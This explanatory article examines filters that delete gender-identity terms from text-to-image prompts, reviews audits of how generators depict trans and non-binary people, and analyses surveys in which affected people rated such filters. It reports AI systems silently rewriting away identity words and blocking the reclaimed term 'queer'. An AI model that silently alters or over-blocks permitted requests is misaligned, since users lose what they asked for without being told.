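# Filters that suppress gender-identity terms in text-to-image generation, and why affected communities reject them

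## How image generators handle gender-identity terms, and what goes wrong

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These models reached a mass audience in the summer of 2022, when DALL·E mini, a free web generator, went viral and its users were making about 50,000 images a day. Some users posted images that repeated old stereotypes, such as white men as programmers and chief executives. Prompts that named a transgender or non-binary person led to other problems. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) compared three well-known generators of the time and found that images were more likely to contain nudity or flags when prompts used words such as "transgender", "queer" and "two-spirit" than when they used "man" or "woman".

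Retraining a model on better pictures is slow and expensive. A heuristic filter is cheaper because it applies a simple fixed rule around the generator without changing the generator itself. One such rule, term suppression, deletes words such as "transgender" and "non-binary" from the prompt, and the generator draws whatever the rest describes. A broader version deletes every gender word, including "woman" and "man". Term suppression still gives the user an image, whereas a refusal does not. A developer could also leave the prompt alone and attach an offensiveness warning, which tells the user that the picture might offend. When Ungless and colleagues described these options to 35 people from the affected groups, each option's average score was below neutral.

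### The vocabulary

Transgender, or trans, people have a gender different from the one they were assigned at birth, while cisgender people have the same one. Non-binary people are not exclusively men or women, and many also call themselves trans. "Enby" is an informal word for a non-binary person, and "genderqueer" overlaps heavily with "non-binary". Some Indigenous people in North America use "two-spirit" for genders and social roles outside the categories of man and woman. The term belongs to Indigenous communities, so it has an ethnic meaning as well as a gendered one. All of these words are gender-identity terms when used in a prompt, as are "woman" and "man".

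Ungless and colleagues use "non-cisgender" as an umbrella term for anyone who is not a cisgender man or woman. They include "latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". That choice is debatable because many people the word describes are cisgender, and the researchers acknowledge that it has more than one meaning. The choice affects the study's figures because the results for "latinx" images sometimes differed from the rest.

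Two kinds of harm come up throughout this literature. Representational harm comes from how pictures and texts depict a group or leave it out. Allocational harm comes from giving a group less access to something useful, such as a job or a working service. A generator that keeps depicting trans women undressed does representational harm. If it also fails to give a trans shop owner a usable picture for an advertisement, it does allocational harm too.

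Erasure and stigmatisation are both representational harms. Erasure makes a group invisible or treats it as if it did not exist, while stigmatisation marks it as shameful, offensive or unfit for general view. A filter can replace stigmatisation with erasure. Deleting "transgender" from a prompt may well prevent a degrading picture of a trans woman, but only by preventing any recognisable picture of her.

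### How a prompt becomes a picture

Ungless and colleagues gave OpenAI's DALL·E 2 the prompt "Transgender woman at a corporate event". In a commercial service of 2026, the same prompt would pass through several stages, and a rule could detect the word "transgender" at any of them.

Some services check a request before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that assess each request at this stage, and the service refuses those that count as violations. A cruder check uses a list of forbidden words. A developer who wanted to suppress gender-identity terms could use the same list to delete matching words and send the rest of the prompt to the model. "Trans woman at a corporate event" would then become "Woman at a corporate event".

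Next, a language model may rewrite the prompt. Short prompts often don't specify details such as clothing, lighting or the number of people, and a longer description often gives a better picture. The newsletter Popular AI points out in *ChatGPT image bias* (2026) that automatic rewriting can add details about people that the user never requested. Rewriting can also remove details. A standing instruction to describe people "neutrally" might change "trans woman" to "a professional woman in a navy suit", and a user who sees only the picture would not know that "trans" had been removed. Recent systems do more than paraphrase at this stage. ChatGPT Images 2.0 runs a reasoning step before drawing and can search the web during it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*.

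The text then goes to a text encoder, which splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns them into lists of numbers. Training shapes those numbers so that texts accompanying similar pictures have similar numbers. A long word may be split into several tokens, so "transgender" and "cisgender" can share the token "gender". A rule could remove a token at this stage or shift its numbers towards those of another word.

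The generator turns the numbers into an image. Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, in *Exclusive Flux*, explain the most common type, the diffusion model. In training, the program takes a picture with its caption, adds visual noise layer by layer until nothing else is left, and learns to predict the noise so that it can take it away again. To make a new picture it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with the encoded prompt steering the removal. Many diffusion models make two predictions per step, one with the prompt (p) and one with an empty prompt (e), and combine them as

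e + s × (p − e),

where s is a number well above 1, commonly about 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The formula multiplies whatever the prompt contributes. If the word "transgender" brings a lopsided set of associations with it, they get multiplied as well.

In the same formula, a developer can replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, which moves the picture away from whatever the list describes. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the list that Freepik suggests for its F-Lite model, which includes "disfigured face" and "bad anatomy". Putting an identity term on such a list would have a stronger effect than deleting the term, because the generator would steer away from everything it associates with the word.

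Finally, software may check the finished image. OpenAI describes a monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that checks text and image inputs, then the output, and blocks images that violate policy before the user sees them. An offensiveness warning would also be added at this stage.

Some generators don't separate these stages as clearly. The image generation that OpenAI released in March 2025 is "embedded natively" in a general-purpose language model (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025), whereas the earlier DALL·E models were separate programs. Developers of such a system have no stand-alone encoder to edit, but they can still give the model instructions and check both the prompt and the finished image.

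The word "transgender" shifts the picture towards whatever appeared alongside it in the training captions, and no part of the image generator stores facts about what being transgender is.

### The 2023 image analysis

While playing with DALL·E mini, Ungless and colleagues noticed that non-cisgender identity terms tended to produce cartoonish figures in the colours of pride flags, and that almost all of the figures depicted white people. They worried that such pictures would feed the belief that these identities are not real, so they set out to count how often image generators produced them.

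They built prompts from ten templates. Five were bare phrases such as "A [identity] person". The other five came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web captions, and represented commercial uses OpenAI had foreseen for DALL·E 2: a person at a corporate event, people enjoying a public park in summer, a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch. The team inserted ten words into the templates (cisgender, transgender, trans, nonbinary, enby, genderqueer, gender non-conforming, queer, latinx, two-spirit), combining them with "man", "woman" or "person" where that made sense, and with different pronouns. Including versions with none of the ten words, there were 231 prompts, all in English.

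The versions without an identity word are the important comparison. An image captioned "a woman" nearly always shows a cisgender woman, so Ungless and colleagues treat "woman" as implicitly cisgender and "cisgender woman" as explicitly cisgender.

The team sent each prompt to DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and requested four images from each, which would give nearly 2,800 images if every request succeeded. Six annotators from the team's own institutions labelled 984 of them. They noted whether each image showed a person, a visible face, anyone clearly non-white, a torso or crotch that was bare or implied to be bare, or any flags, symbols or text. They also rated its photorealism on a four-point scale. Two annotators both labelled an extra 100 images, and their agreement averaged 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but was only 0.56 for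 flags.

The main counts pool all three generators. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions and suits small samples.

| What annotators saw | Identity terms in the prompt | Share of images | Compared with implicitly cisgender prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, actual or implied | two-spirit | 14% | p = .009 |
| Nudity, actual or implied | trans | 12% | p = .016 |
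| Nudity, actual or implied | explicitly cisgender | 8% | no test reported |
| Flags | queer | 18% | p < .001 |
| Flags | latinx | 15% | no test reported |
| Flags | trans | 12% | no test reported |
| Symbols or text | non-binary | 28% | p = .038 |

Nudity is the most serious of these. Stable Diffusion showed far more bare skin for "Transgender men tour and enjoy the public park in summer" than for the same sentence beginning with "Men". Some of its images were graphic and showed genitalia. Counts of nude images probably understate the problem because Stable Diffusion's own safety check had already replaced some pictures with black squares.

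The 8% nudity rate for explicitly cisgender prompts seems odd, since cisgender people are the norm in the training data. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the fragment "gender" may have triggered the nudity. If so, at least part of the effect comes from the wording of the prompt and has little to do with who is in the picture.

The photorealism result is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Average scores ran from 2.2 for two-spirit terms to 2.8, the most realistic, for "latinx", which the study counts as a non-cisgender term. Implicitly cisgender phrases averaged 2.7, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences. One of the ten templates also asked for a vector illustration, which shouldn't look like a photograph. The images for two-spirit prompts were visibly poor, though. The generators often drew two people, apparently taking "two" literally, and put them in an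 approximation of traditional Indigenous dress.

The paper gives four p-values. A strict correction for running four tests would lower the usual significance threshold from .05 to .0125. The results for queer flags and two-spirit nudity would still pass, but trans nudity (.016) would narrowly miss and non-binary symbols (.038) would clearly miss. Images from the same prompt also resemble each other, so the 984 images carry less information than 984 independent ones would. The exact figure of 12% for the trans result is therefore less trustworthy than its direction, which is still believable given the paired examples and the fact that Stable Diffusion's safety check flagged "transgender" more often than any other identity.

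The team noticed that images of transgender women often showed beards or muscular frames, as in all the DALL·E 2 pictures that the paper shows for the corporate-event prompt. Many trans women have such features, and there is nothing wrong with drawing them, but a generator that draws trans women only this way is repeating a stereotype. The annotation scheme had no category for this pattern, so there is no figure for how often it occurred.

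Adding "transgender" to a prompt can produce nude images, and Ungless and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people caption training images. Captions mention what is unexpected. The caption on a holiday snapshot of a trans woman will usually say "woman", if it mentions her gender at all, so it doesn't help train the generator to depict trans women. Captions include "transgender" when being trans is the point of the picture, and online that includes a great deal of pornography. The paper cites Thomas Billard's 2019 work on pornography and attitudes to transgender people, and a 2021 study by Annalisa Anzani and colleagues on fetishisation. By the same logic, captions with "queer" or "nonbinary" are more likely to accompany images of marches, flags or posters with lettering, so the generator produces flags and lettering.

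This explanation fits the results well, and the team had predicted more sexual content before counting it. But they studied the generated images and did not count training captions, so the explanation is a good inference that has not been measured. They could have tried to count captions for Stable Diffusion, whose training pairs came from the public LAION collection, but not for DALL·E 2, because OpenAI did not publish its training data.

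### What later generators draw

All three generators are now obsolete. The next widely read test came in April 2024, when Wired tried DALL·E 3, Midjourney and the video generator Sora. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who use such tools, says the test produced highly stereotypical pictures of queer people and gives purple hair as its example. GZERO Media also mentioned the purple hair, and added that the generators tended to show white people when the prompt didn't specify ethnicity. These were a reporter's tests, and the later accounts describe a pattern without saying how often it occurred.

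Xtra's *How AI image generators fail queer and trans people* reports evidence that the final report of the Cass Review, on trans healthcare in the U.K., used AI-generated pictures of trans youth. A later essay in Xtra criticizes those pictures for suggesting that every non-binary young person has short pink hair. The same essay acknowledges that much of the output since 2022 has improved, calling it "fixed—or at least restricted". The difference matters because, from outside, a generator that draws trans people well can be hard to tell from one with a rule that avoids depicting them. OpenAI told Wired that it was researching changes to both Sora's training data and users' prompts to reduce bias, but gave no details, as Frank Landymore reported for Futurism.

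The most careful recent measurements are for the phrase "non-binary person". Dinkar and colleagues generated pictures of men, women and non-binary people with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its makers trained only on images marked safe for work. Every prompt added a trait, such as lush lips, thin eyelids or large ears, which the team had sorted as positive, neutral or negative with the help of GPT-4. Sixty people in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each picture. The team recruited women and non-binary people, though the paper's demographic table lists all sixty as women.

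Raters placed 22% of all the pictures somewhere on the sexualised side of the scale. The paper's abstract says that non-binary people came out both younger and more sexualised, but the detailed results support this only for prompts with a negative trait. Non-binary figures from those prompts were rated significantly more sexualised (p = .006), apparently in comparison with women described neutrally, who had the lowest ratings of all. Men also scored above that baseline, under both positive and negative prompts, so sexualisation was not unique to non-binary people. A youthful appearance came closer to being unique to them, since raters judged the non-binary figures from negative prompts to be younger than the women in every condition and younger than non-binary figures with positive traits. With neutral traits, non-binary people also looked less realistic than men, by about 0.4 of a point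 on a six-point scale, which faintly resembles the cartoons of 2022.

For half of the pictures in this study, a small language model first expanded the phrase into a full description. Ratings of these pictures did not differ significantly from ratings of the rest. This is weak evidence against the idea that rewriting prompts is enough to improve the output, but the test pooled all genders, and the language models were much weaker than those in commercial services.

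A 2025 audit by Vonderhaar and colleagues found a different failure, in which the identity term had little effect. The researchers generated 160 pictures per prompt with Fluxmania V, a variant of the Flux generator. "Romantic couple" produced what they classed as a heterosexual couple 96.9% of the time. With "non-binary couple" the figure was still 85.6%, and only six of the 160 pictures contained anyone whom they read as non-binary. A prompt that placed a couple at a Pride parade without specifying their identity produced twelve such pictures, twice as many. This finding is awkward for anyone considering term suppression, because most of the "non-binary couple" pictures already look as though a filter had deleted the identity term.

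The researchers sorted figures by conventional appearance, a weakness they partly acknowledge, since two non-binary people may look to an observer exactly like a man and a woman. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes the general point that a generated image contains no real person, so it has only perceived gender and nobody can measure gender identity from it. The comparison with the control prompt still holds because the same researchers sorted both sets. Another of the study's figures is less reliable. Of the people the researchers did read as non-binary, 97.7% were masculine-looking and wore feminine clothing. That may reflect a narrow stereotype in Flux, but researchers who look for a mix of masculine and feminine signals will mainly classify people who show that mix as non-binary.

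The same doubt applies to counts of default depictions, the people a model draws when the prompt leaves gender open. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used an image-reading model to label 5,675,715 depicted people, with "nonbinary" among the options. The model applied that label to 332, about one in 17,000, which was too few to analyse. The low count must be partly due to the labelling model's tendency not to use the label. A small test of a current product suggests a similar pattern for couples. Ball (2026), in *AI is making the world straighter*, asked the latest ChatGPT ten times for a happy couple kissing on holiday and got ten couples who all appeared to be straight and white.

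Image generators still sometimes add flags when prompted about sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT-Image-1-mini to make faces look "gay" or "straight". In a pilot, the models sometimes added rainbow pins or flags, so the team forbade symbols in the main experiment. Image classifiers could still tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The study covers sexual orientation, and its findings may not carry over to words like "transgender".

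As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison of the same prompt with and without the identity word on the generators that most people now use. There is no current nudity rate for "transgender woman" and no recent figure of any kind for two-spirit people. The products also change quickly, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. Outside auditors would also have trouble isolating the generator's behavior, because the rewriting and the checks also affect which picture the user sees. If "transgender woman at a corporate event" now produces a fully dressed woman in an office, the cause could be better training data, a rewritten prompt, or a rule that removed "transgender".

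## The survey and interviews: who was asked, and how each option was rated

Ungless and colleagues, who counted nude and cartoonish pictures for the 2023 study, also surveyed 35 non-cisgender people about what an image generator should do with words like "transgender", then interviewed four of them. No other published study appears to have asked members of these groups to rate specific filters for image generators, so the evidence depends heavily on who the 35 were and what they rated.

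### Who answered

The team wanted people with a non-cisgender identity and some familiarity with AI. It posted invitations on social media and in the community group of Queer in AI, an organisation for queer people who work on or study AI. The invitations avoided the words "trans" and "transgender", which may have helped reach people who don't use those words for themselves. Even so, 30 of the 35 respondents said they were trans.

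The requirement to know something about AI came from an earlier survey, reported in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021). It asked 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI about harms from language software. People who know how a model learns can think of likely failures without researchers suggesting any. Dev and colleagues intended their survey mainly to test the questions, and Ungless and colleagues reused many of its demographic items.

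Respondents were between 19 and 57 years old, with an average age of 30. Twenty-five chose "nonbinary" to describe their gender, often together with other terms. Seven chose "genderqueer" and six "agender". Ten were students, and the next most common occupation was software engineer. The group also included a therapist and a photographer. On average, they rated their knowledge of AI at 3.8 out of 5. Twenty-eight had tried a text-to-image system, though some may have done so only while answering the survey.

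### The harm they expected

Before rating anything, respondents read a short explanation of how text-to-image models learn, with an example picture from Craiyon (formerly DALL·E mini) and a passage from OpenAI's documentation about possible commercial uses of DALL·E 2. The team then asked whether such uses could have undesirable outcomes for non-cisgender people, and 33 of the 35 said yes. The average severity rating was 3.3 on a scale from 1 ("No impact on lives") to 5 ("Significantly hinders lives").

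Respondents expected harm mostly in fields where pictures of people are central. Thirty-three selected marketing, 32 education, 30 art and creative work, and 25 research, but only 13 selected architecture, real estate and design. The question was mandatory even for the two people who had foreseen no harm. One of them selected education, so the education count is slightly inflated.

The team also asked respondents for a specific scenario in which harm might occur. Two researchers sorted the written answers using a list of 17 codes and agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.74, interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha). Nearly all the scenarios involved representational harm. More surprisingly, explicit mentions of deliberate abuse far outnumbered mentions of accidents. Respondents imagined people making propaganda or transphobic pictures, or generating images to train software that would try to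 recognise trans people.

That complicates the ratings that followed, because the team designed its filters for innocent prompts that return degrading images and never asked respondents to rate a rule aimed at malicious users.

### The seven options

Some of the seven options came from rules the researchers had seen in existing generators, and others from casual conversations with colleagues and community members about the pictures in the image analysis. Only five of the options are filters, though the paper introduces all seven as simple heuristics. Of the other two, one leaves the generator unchanged and one retrains it.

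Respondents rated each option from 1 ("Extremely dissatisfied") to 7 ("Extremely satisfied"), with 4 as neutral. The labels at both ends also included whether the respondent would like to see the option implemented.

| Option | Mean rating | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on more images of non-cisgender people | 5.3 | 7 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 | 3 |
| Follow the prompt, but warn that the picture might be offensive | 3.0 | 2 |
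| Ignore non-cisgender terms, but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 | 1 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms, with a notice that explains this | 2.7 | 1 |
| Ignore all gender-identity terms | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms | 2.0 | 1 |

On average, respondents rated all five filters lower than leaving the generator unchanged. They also disliked leaving it unchanged, mainly because they worried about stereotypes. Only adding more training data scored above neutral. The team didn't ask anyone to choose between options, so this ranking comes from comparing average ratings.

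The most common rating for each of the four options that drop words from the prompt was 1, the worst possible score. The offensiveness warning, which leaves the prompt intact, scored a little better.

Silently ignoring non-cisgender terms scored an average of 2.0. Telling the user about it raised the average to 2.7, and adding a symbol raised it to 2.8. Each change closed about half the gap to "change nothing", so some of the dislike seems to be about concealment, but much of it remains when the developer is open about the rule. Ignoring everyone's gender terms, which is at least even-handed, scored only half a point higher than ignoring just the non-cisgender ones.

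How far can averages from 35 people be trusted? The paper reports no standard deviations or significance tests for the ratings. The scale itself puts a ceiling on the uncertainty, though. If ratings run from 1 to 7 and their mean is m, their variance cannot exceed

(7 − m) × (m − 1).

For silent suppression, the variance is at most 5 × 1 = 5, so the standard deviation is at most about 2.2. Dividing by the square root of 35 gives a standard error of at most 0.38, which puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at about 2.8 or lower, well below the neutral 4. By the same calculation, the intervals for the other filters are below 4, though only barely for warnings, and the interval for more training data is above 4. The rating for "change nothing" could be neutral. These calculations assume that the respondents were a random sample of non-cisgender people, which they were not.

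The differences between options are less certain. The warning scored half a point below "change nothing", a gap of about 18 rating points in total across 35 people, so six respondents who each rated the warning three points higher would erase it. The 1.5-point gap between silent suppression and "change nothing" is three times as large and much harder to attribute to chance. Since the same people rated every option, a test on each person's own differences would settle the matter, but the team withheld the raw answers because they might identify respondents.

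### Was the rejection "almost universal"?

Ungless and colleagues write in their discussion that respondents "almost universally rejected" heuristic solutions, but the milder "widely rejected" in their abstract fits the answers better.

The stronger phrase is fair for silent suppression, since no respondent was clearly satisfied with it, but it is wrong for the offensiveness warning. Ratings of the warning had two peaks, one from a group that disliked it and one from a group that was slightly satisfied, and some respondents thought it would do as an interim measure. A small number were satisfied with the added symbol, and a few accepted the explanatory notice as a short-term fix. The paper's appendix calls the notice "largely but not universally unpopular".

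An average hides this sort of split. A mean of 3.0 from 35 people is possible even if 17 of them rated the option 5. The actual ratings were less polarised, but the mean alone doesn't show that. For silent suppression, which had a mean of 2.0, at most eight people could have given a rating of 5 or higher.

The people who rejected filters disagreed about what should happen instead. Some preferred "change nothing". Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) note in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* that some of the 2023 respondents had opposed any safeguards on image generation. Some also criticised adding training data, partly because collecting labelled pictures of a marginalised group could put people at risk.

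The options respondents rated did not include refusal, which is a common practice. Ungless and colleagues believe that respondents would probably have rejected it too, given how often they objected to going unrepresented. That is a sensible guess, but some people might prefer refusal to silent suppression because it doesn't produce a picture of somebody else.

### The interviews

A rating on a seven-point scale cannot describe how someone would like to appear in a picture, so the team invited six respondents to talk at more length. They chose people who differed in gender identity, sexuality, ethnicity, occupation and country, and also in how they had rated the options. Four accepted:

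- A, a white bisexual person of 43, who is non-binary and, among queer people, uses "genderfluid" or "agender"
- B, a pansexual non-binary person of 33, of Black, South American Indigenous, Middle Eastern and white descent
- C, a white Bulgarian of 30, who is bisexual and genderqueer
- D, a Hispanic person of 38, who is agender, trans and non-binary

Eddie Ungless, the study's first author and a member of the community under study, conducted the interviews. Interviewee D thought this mattered and told Ungless that a cisgender interviewer's research would be "coloured through the lens" of their perspective. After some demographic questions, the interviews had no fixed script. Ungless asked about possible harms and how the interviewees wanted generators to handle their identities, then followed up on whatever they raised.

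A single coder labelled the transcripts with 41 codes and grouped these into seven themes, which all three researchers then discussed:

1. harmful output
2. being unable to use the current technology
3. rejection of the heuristics
4. the need for community input
5. the need for transparency and regulation
6. a desire for authentic representation
7. the technology's potential for good

Under the second theme, interviewees felt that the generators didn't work as easily for them as for cisgender people. This is an allocational complaint, whereas the survey answers were almost entirely about representation. One of the four interviewees thought nobody should use the technology at all. Others were keener, with B talking about "gender affirmative" pictures and A about creating a persona "perfectly aligned with what you want". When they discussed regulation, they focused less on filters than on where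 training material comes from, and two of them were worried about artists.

The interview findings on filters match the survey results. Interviewees feared that suppression would erase the community and that warning labels would teach the public to associate it with offensiveness. Rejection emerged as a theme even though the team had deliberately picked people with varied attitudes to the options, which makes the finding more meaningful. But the paper doesn't give a count for each theme, and all four interviewees came from the original 35, so the interviews add detail about the same group but can't independently confirm the survey results.

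### Weak points in the sample and the questions

Ungless and colleagues count 30 of the 35 respondents as white, combining 26 who described themselves as white or Caucasian with four who named a European origin. Only three identified as Black, Latinx or Indigenous. By the team's count, 34 lived in Western countries and one lived in Colombia.

This matters most for two-spirit people, whom the generators had depicted worst. Prompts with "two-spirit" had produced the highest rate of nudity and the least realistic pictures. The survey form offered "two-spirit" as an answer, but nobody chose it. The ratings that refer to "non-cisgender terms" therefore cover "two-spirit" with no evident input from two-spirit people, although suppressing the word would remove an Indigenous identity as well as a gendered one.

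Trans women were almost as scarce among the participants. None took part in the interviews, an omission the researchers regret. In the survey, eight people selected "female" and one wrote in "woman", but some of them may not be trans women. A copying error had also replaced "man" and "woman" on the form with "male" and "female", words that many people associate with biological sex. Only one respondent selected "male", so trans men may have been nearly absent as well. The stereotyped beards that the team noticed were in pictures of trans women. Trans women might plausibly weigh a degrading picture against no picture differently from a group made up mostly of non-binary people, but the study can't show whether they do.

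The team did not pay participants. People who answer a long questionnaire about AI and gender for free probably care about the subject more than most, so the survey probably underrepresents people who would be indifferent to a warning label. Requiring participants to know about AI may have skewed the answers further. People who build these systems often propose more training data as a remedy, and a software engineer may find it more convincing than a member of the public would.

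The researchers acknowledge that they may have primed respondents by telling them the study was about harm. They argue that respondents felt free to reject the premise, but this defence is weak, since only two did. Still, priming is a poor explanation for the low scores. Spending several minutes imagining the harm a generator might do should make people more willing to restrain it, yet the respondents preferred to leave it alone.

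The wording also made the comparison between options uneven. The training option said the model would be trained on additional images "so it better learns to generate images of non-cisgender people". The description of silent suppression explained what the rule does to the prompt but didn't mention the benefit of fewer pornographic or distorted pictures. Only the option with an explanatory notice mentioned avoiding misrepresentation. Respondents could still think of the missing benefit themselves, and the comment box asked about benefits as well as harms. The procedure also doesn't appear to have included the nude images that a filter would have blocked.

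Participants also didn't try the filters. They rated each option from a description of about a sentence on a form, and they might have reacted differently after typing "trans woman at a wedding" twenty times and getting a cisgender bride each time, or after getting pornography. Hands-on research is feasible. The queer artists in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, at least five of whom were trans or non-binary, attempted 2,092 prompts with DALL·E 3. But they explored the commercial product as it stood and didn't compare it with and without a given rule.

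The "change nothing" option referred to the generators of 2022. If current generators draw trans people better, as some observers think, the option would presumably score above 3.5 today, and a filter would be less useful.

### Larger surveys of attitudes to AI

A useful survey has to seek out groups such as non-binary people, because ordinary recruitment finds very few of them and a bigger sample doesn't automatically fix that. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) collected reactions to Stable Diffusion pictures from people around the world, and three of its 133 valid responses came from non-binary people.

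A team led by Oliver Haimson, who studies social technologies at the University of Michigan, surveyed attitudes toward AI in the United States. The team combined a nationally representative sample with extra trans, non-binary, disabled and racial-minority participants (Haimson, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively, study shows*, 2025), for a total of 742 people (University of Michigan School of Information, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Participants answered general questions, such as whether AI would improve their lives or work and whether they expected to use it. Non-binary people had the most negative attitudes of any group, and trans men and women were also significantly more negative than cisgender people.

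This makes it less likely that the 2023 respondents were an unusually negative group of activists. It also raises the possibility that they rated the filters low because they disliked AI and the companies that make it. Their rating of 5.3 for more training data counts against this, because people who simply disapproved of image generators would not have rated a proposal for improving one that highly.

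Haimson also found that Black participants viewed AI more favourably than white participants did. A less white sample might therefore have rated the 2023 options more favourably, although the finding covers Black participants in general and is weak evidence about those who are trans. People who are optimistic about AI in general could still hate a rule that deletes their identity from a prompt.

The gap had not closed by late 2026, despite much better models. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people in August and September about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Seven of the 21 transgender respondents (33%) felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents. Five of the 21 felt very negative. Yet 62% of the transgender respondents used a chatbot at least daily, so disliking AI doesn't keep people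 from using it, and they would encounter its filters like anyone else. The transgender group was small and recruited through a paid survey platform, and chatbot advice is very different from image generation.

The survey in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* comes closest to fixing the problems with the 2023 sample. Eddie Ungless led this one too, with colleagues at Google. They paid each respondent $55 and set quotas of at least a quarter trans women, a quarter trans men, a quarter non-binary people, and 40% people who were not white. All respondents lived in the United States. The first part was completed by 110 people and the second by 104, and 24 of the 110 had never knowingly used a language model. Respondents were more wary than hostile. Six thought language AI was currently having a net positive effect on trans and non-binary people and 26 a net negative one, while the largest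 group, 38, chose neither. Only 13 were sure they had had a bad experience themselves.

The second part asked what a language model should do with sensitive words, and the answers depended on the user's intention. If a user was clearly reclaiming a slur, using it with pride about their own group, 33 of the 104 respondents thought the model should probably or definitely refuse to respond. If the intention was unclear, 65 did. Respondents gave more support to a gentler intervention, in which the model answers as though the user had typed an inoffensive equivalent. Seventy-four favoured this for reclaimed slurs, and a narrower majority did when the intention was unclear. Most of these respondents could therefore accept a system that replaces one word with another, at least when the replacement still refers to the same people. Term suppression in an image generator does not preserve that reference,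 which may be why it was rated so much lower.

Ungless, Dev and colleagues also asked how often trans and non-binary characters should appear in a model's creative writing when the user hasn't mentioned gender identity. Of the 104 respondents, 80 wanted them to appear as often as in the real population, 22 wanted them more often, and two wanted them less often. People with these views would probably object to a generator removing a trans character whom the user had requested. But the question was about fiction, and respondents did not have to choose between a degrading portrayal and none, which is the choice that developers considering an image filter believe they face.

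## Ignoring only non-cisgender terms

Ungless and colleagues gave survey respondents a one-sentence description of a model that ignores non-cisgender identity terms and generates an image from the rest of the text. Respondents liked this option least, rating it 2.0 out of 7 on average, though it is among the easiest to build. The researchers never built it, but anyone can work out by hand what it would do to a prompt.

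### How the rule changes a prompt

A developer first lists the words to ignore. The ten identity words in the 2023 image analysis, minus "cisgender", could serve as this list. Software then compares the words and phrases in each prompt with the list, deletes any matches and passes the rest to the generator. Nothing in the remaining text shows that a word is missing, so the generator handles it like any other prompt.

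One of the study's templates produces the prompt "Portrait of a smiling transgender woman stroking her dog lying on couch". The rule deletes "transgender", so the generator receives "Portrait of a smiling woman stroking her dog lying on couch". The woman in the picture will almost certainly look cisgender, because that is the default depiction of "woman". The picture may also be very good, and it matches every word the generator received, so the user can't tell from its quality that anything went wrong.

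Other prompts built from the study's templates lose more, or lose something different.

| Prompt | Text that reaches the generator | Likely picture |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender woman at a corporate event | woman at a corporate event | A woman who looks cisgender |
| Cisgender woman at a corporate event | No change | A woman who looks cisgender |
| Nonbinary person at a corporate event | person at a corporate event | A conventional-looking man or woman |
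| Latinx person at a corporate event | person at a corporate event | Probably a white person |
| A demonstration of a group of transgender people practicing their rights | A demonstration of a group of people practicing their rights | A protest about nothing in particular |
| Nonbinary | Nothing | Anything, or an error message |

The rule leaves the crowd in the demonstration prompt but removes the subject. Ignoring "Latinx" can remove ethnicity along with gender, since most of the images in the 2023 analysis contained nobody who was clearly non-white.

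If a prompt contains only ignored terms, the filter leaves it empty. Many diffusion models guide an image using the difference between their predictions for the user's prompt and for an empty one. Here that difference is zero, so the model may produce something unrelated, such as a kitchen or a car. The service could reject the empty prompt, but it would then be refusing the request instead of just ignoring the terms.

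A filter that deletes only identity words can leave pronouns in the prompt. Some of the study's prompts paired non-binary terms with the gender-neutral pronoun "xyr", and deleting the identity words would leave "person stroking xyr dog". The pronoun preserves part of the request, though "xyr" is probably too rare in picture captions to have much effect.

The user's loss is less obvious when a filter changes "nonbinary person" to "person". *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* tested five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families and concluded that the models don't generate features that clearly indicate non-binary gender. But non-binary people have no such features in real life either, and many look like conventional men or women. Someone could reasonably say that a picture of a person is already a picture of a non-binary person.

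In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's writing, non-binary and trans participants disagreed about what the chatbot wrote when a prompt said only "person". Two pointed out that it had left out non-binary and trans identities, and three took offence at the lack of diversity. Those prompts hadn't asked for a non-binary character, so a user who did ask for one and still got the "person" version would have a stronger complaint.

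### Ambiguous words and new ones

Several words on the list have other uses. "Trans" occurs in "trans fat" and "Trans-Siberian Railway", and someone who asks for "a queer old house" may only want it to look odd. A filter that matches parts of words would also alter unrelated words, changing "a transparent vase" to "a parent vase".

"Queer" can also refer to sexual orientation, so a rule meant for gender would turn "queer couple" into "couple", and the generator may well draw a straight one. In all ten of Ball's ChatGPT couples, the man stood on the left and held the camera. QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026) reports that AI systems have started blocking "queer" because of its history as a slur, even though the community has reclaimed it. This claim is about AI systems in general, so it is weak evidence about image generators.

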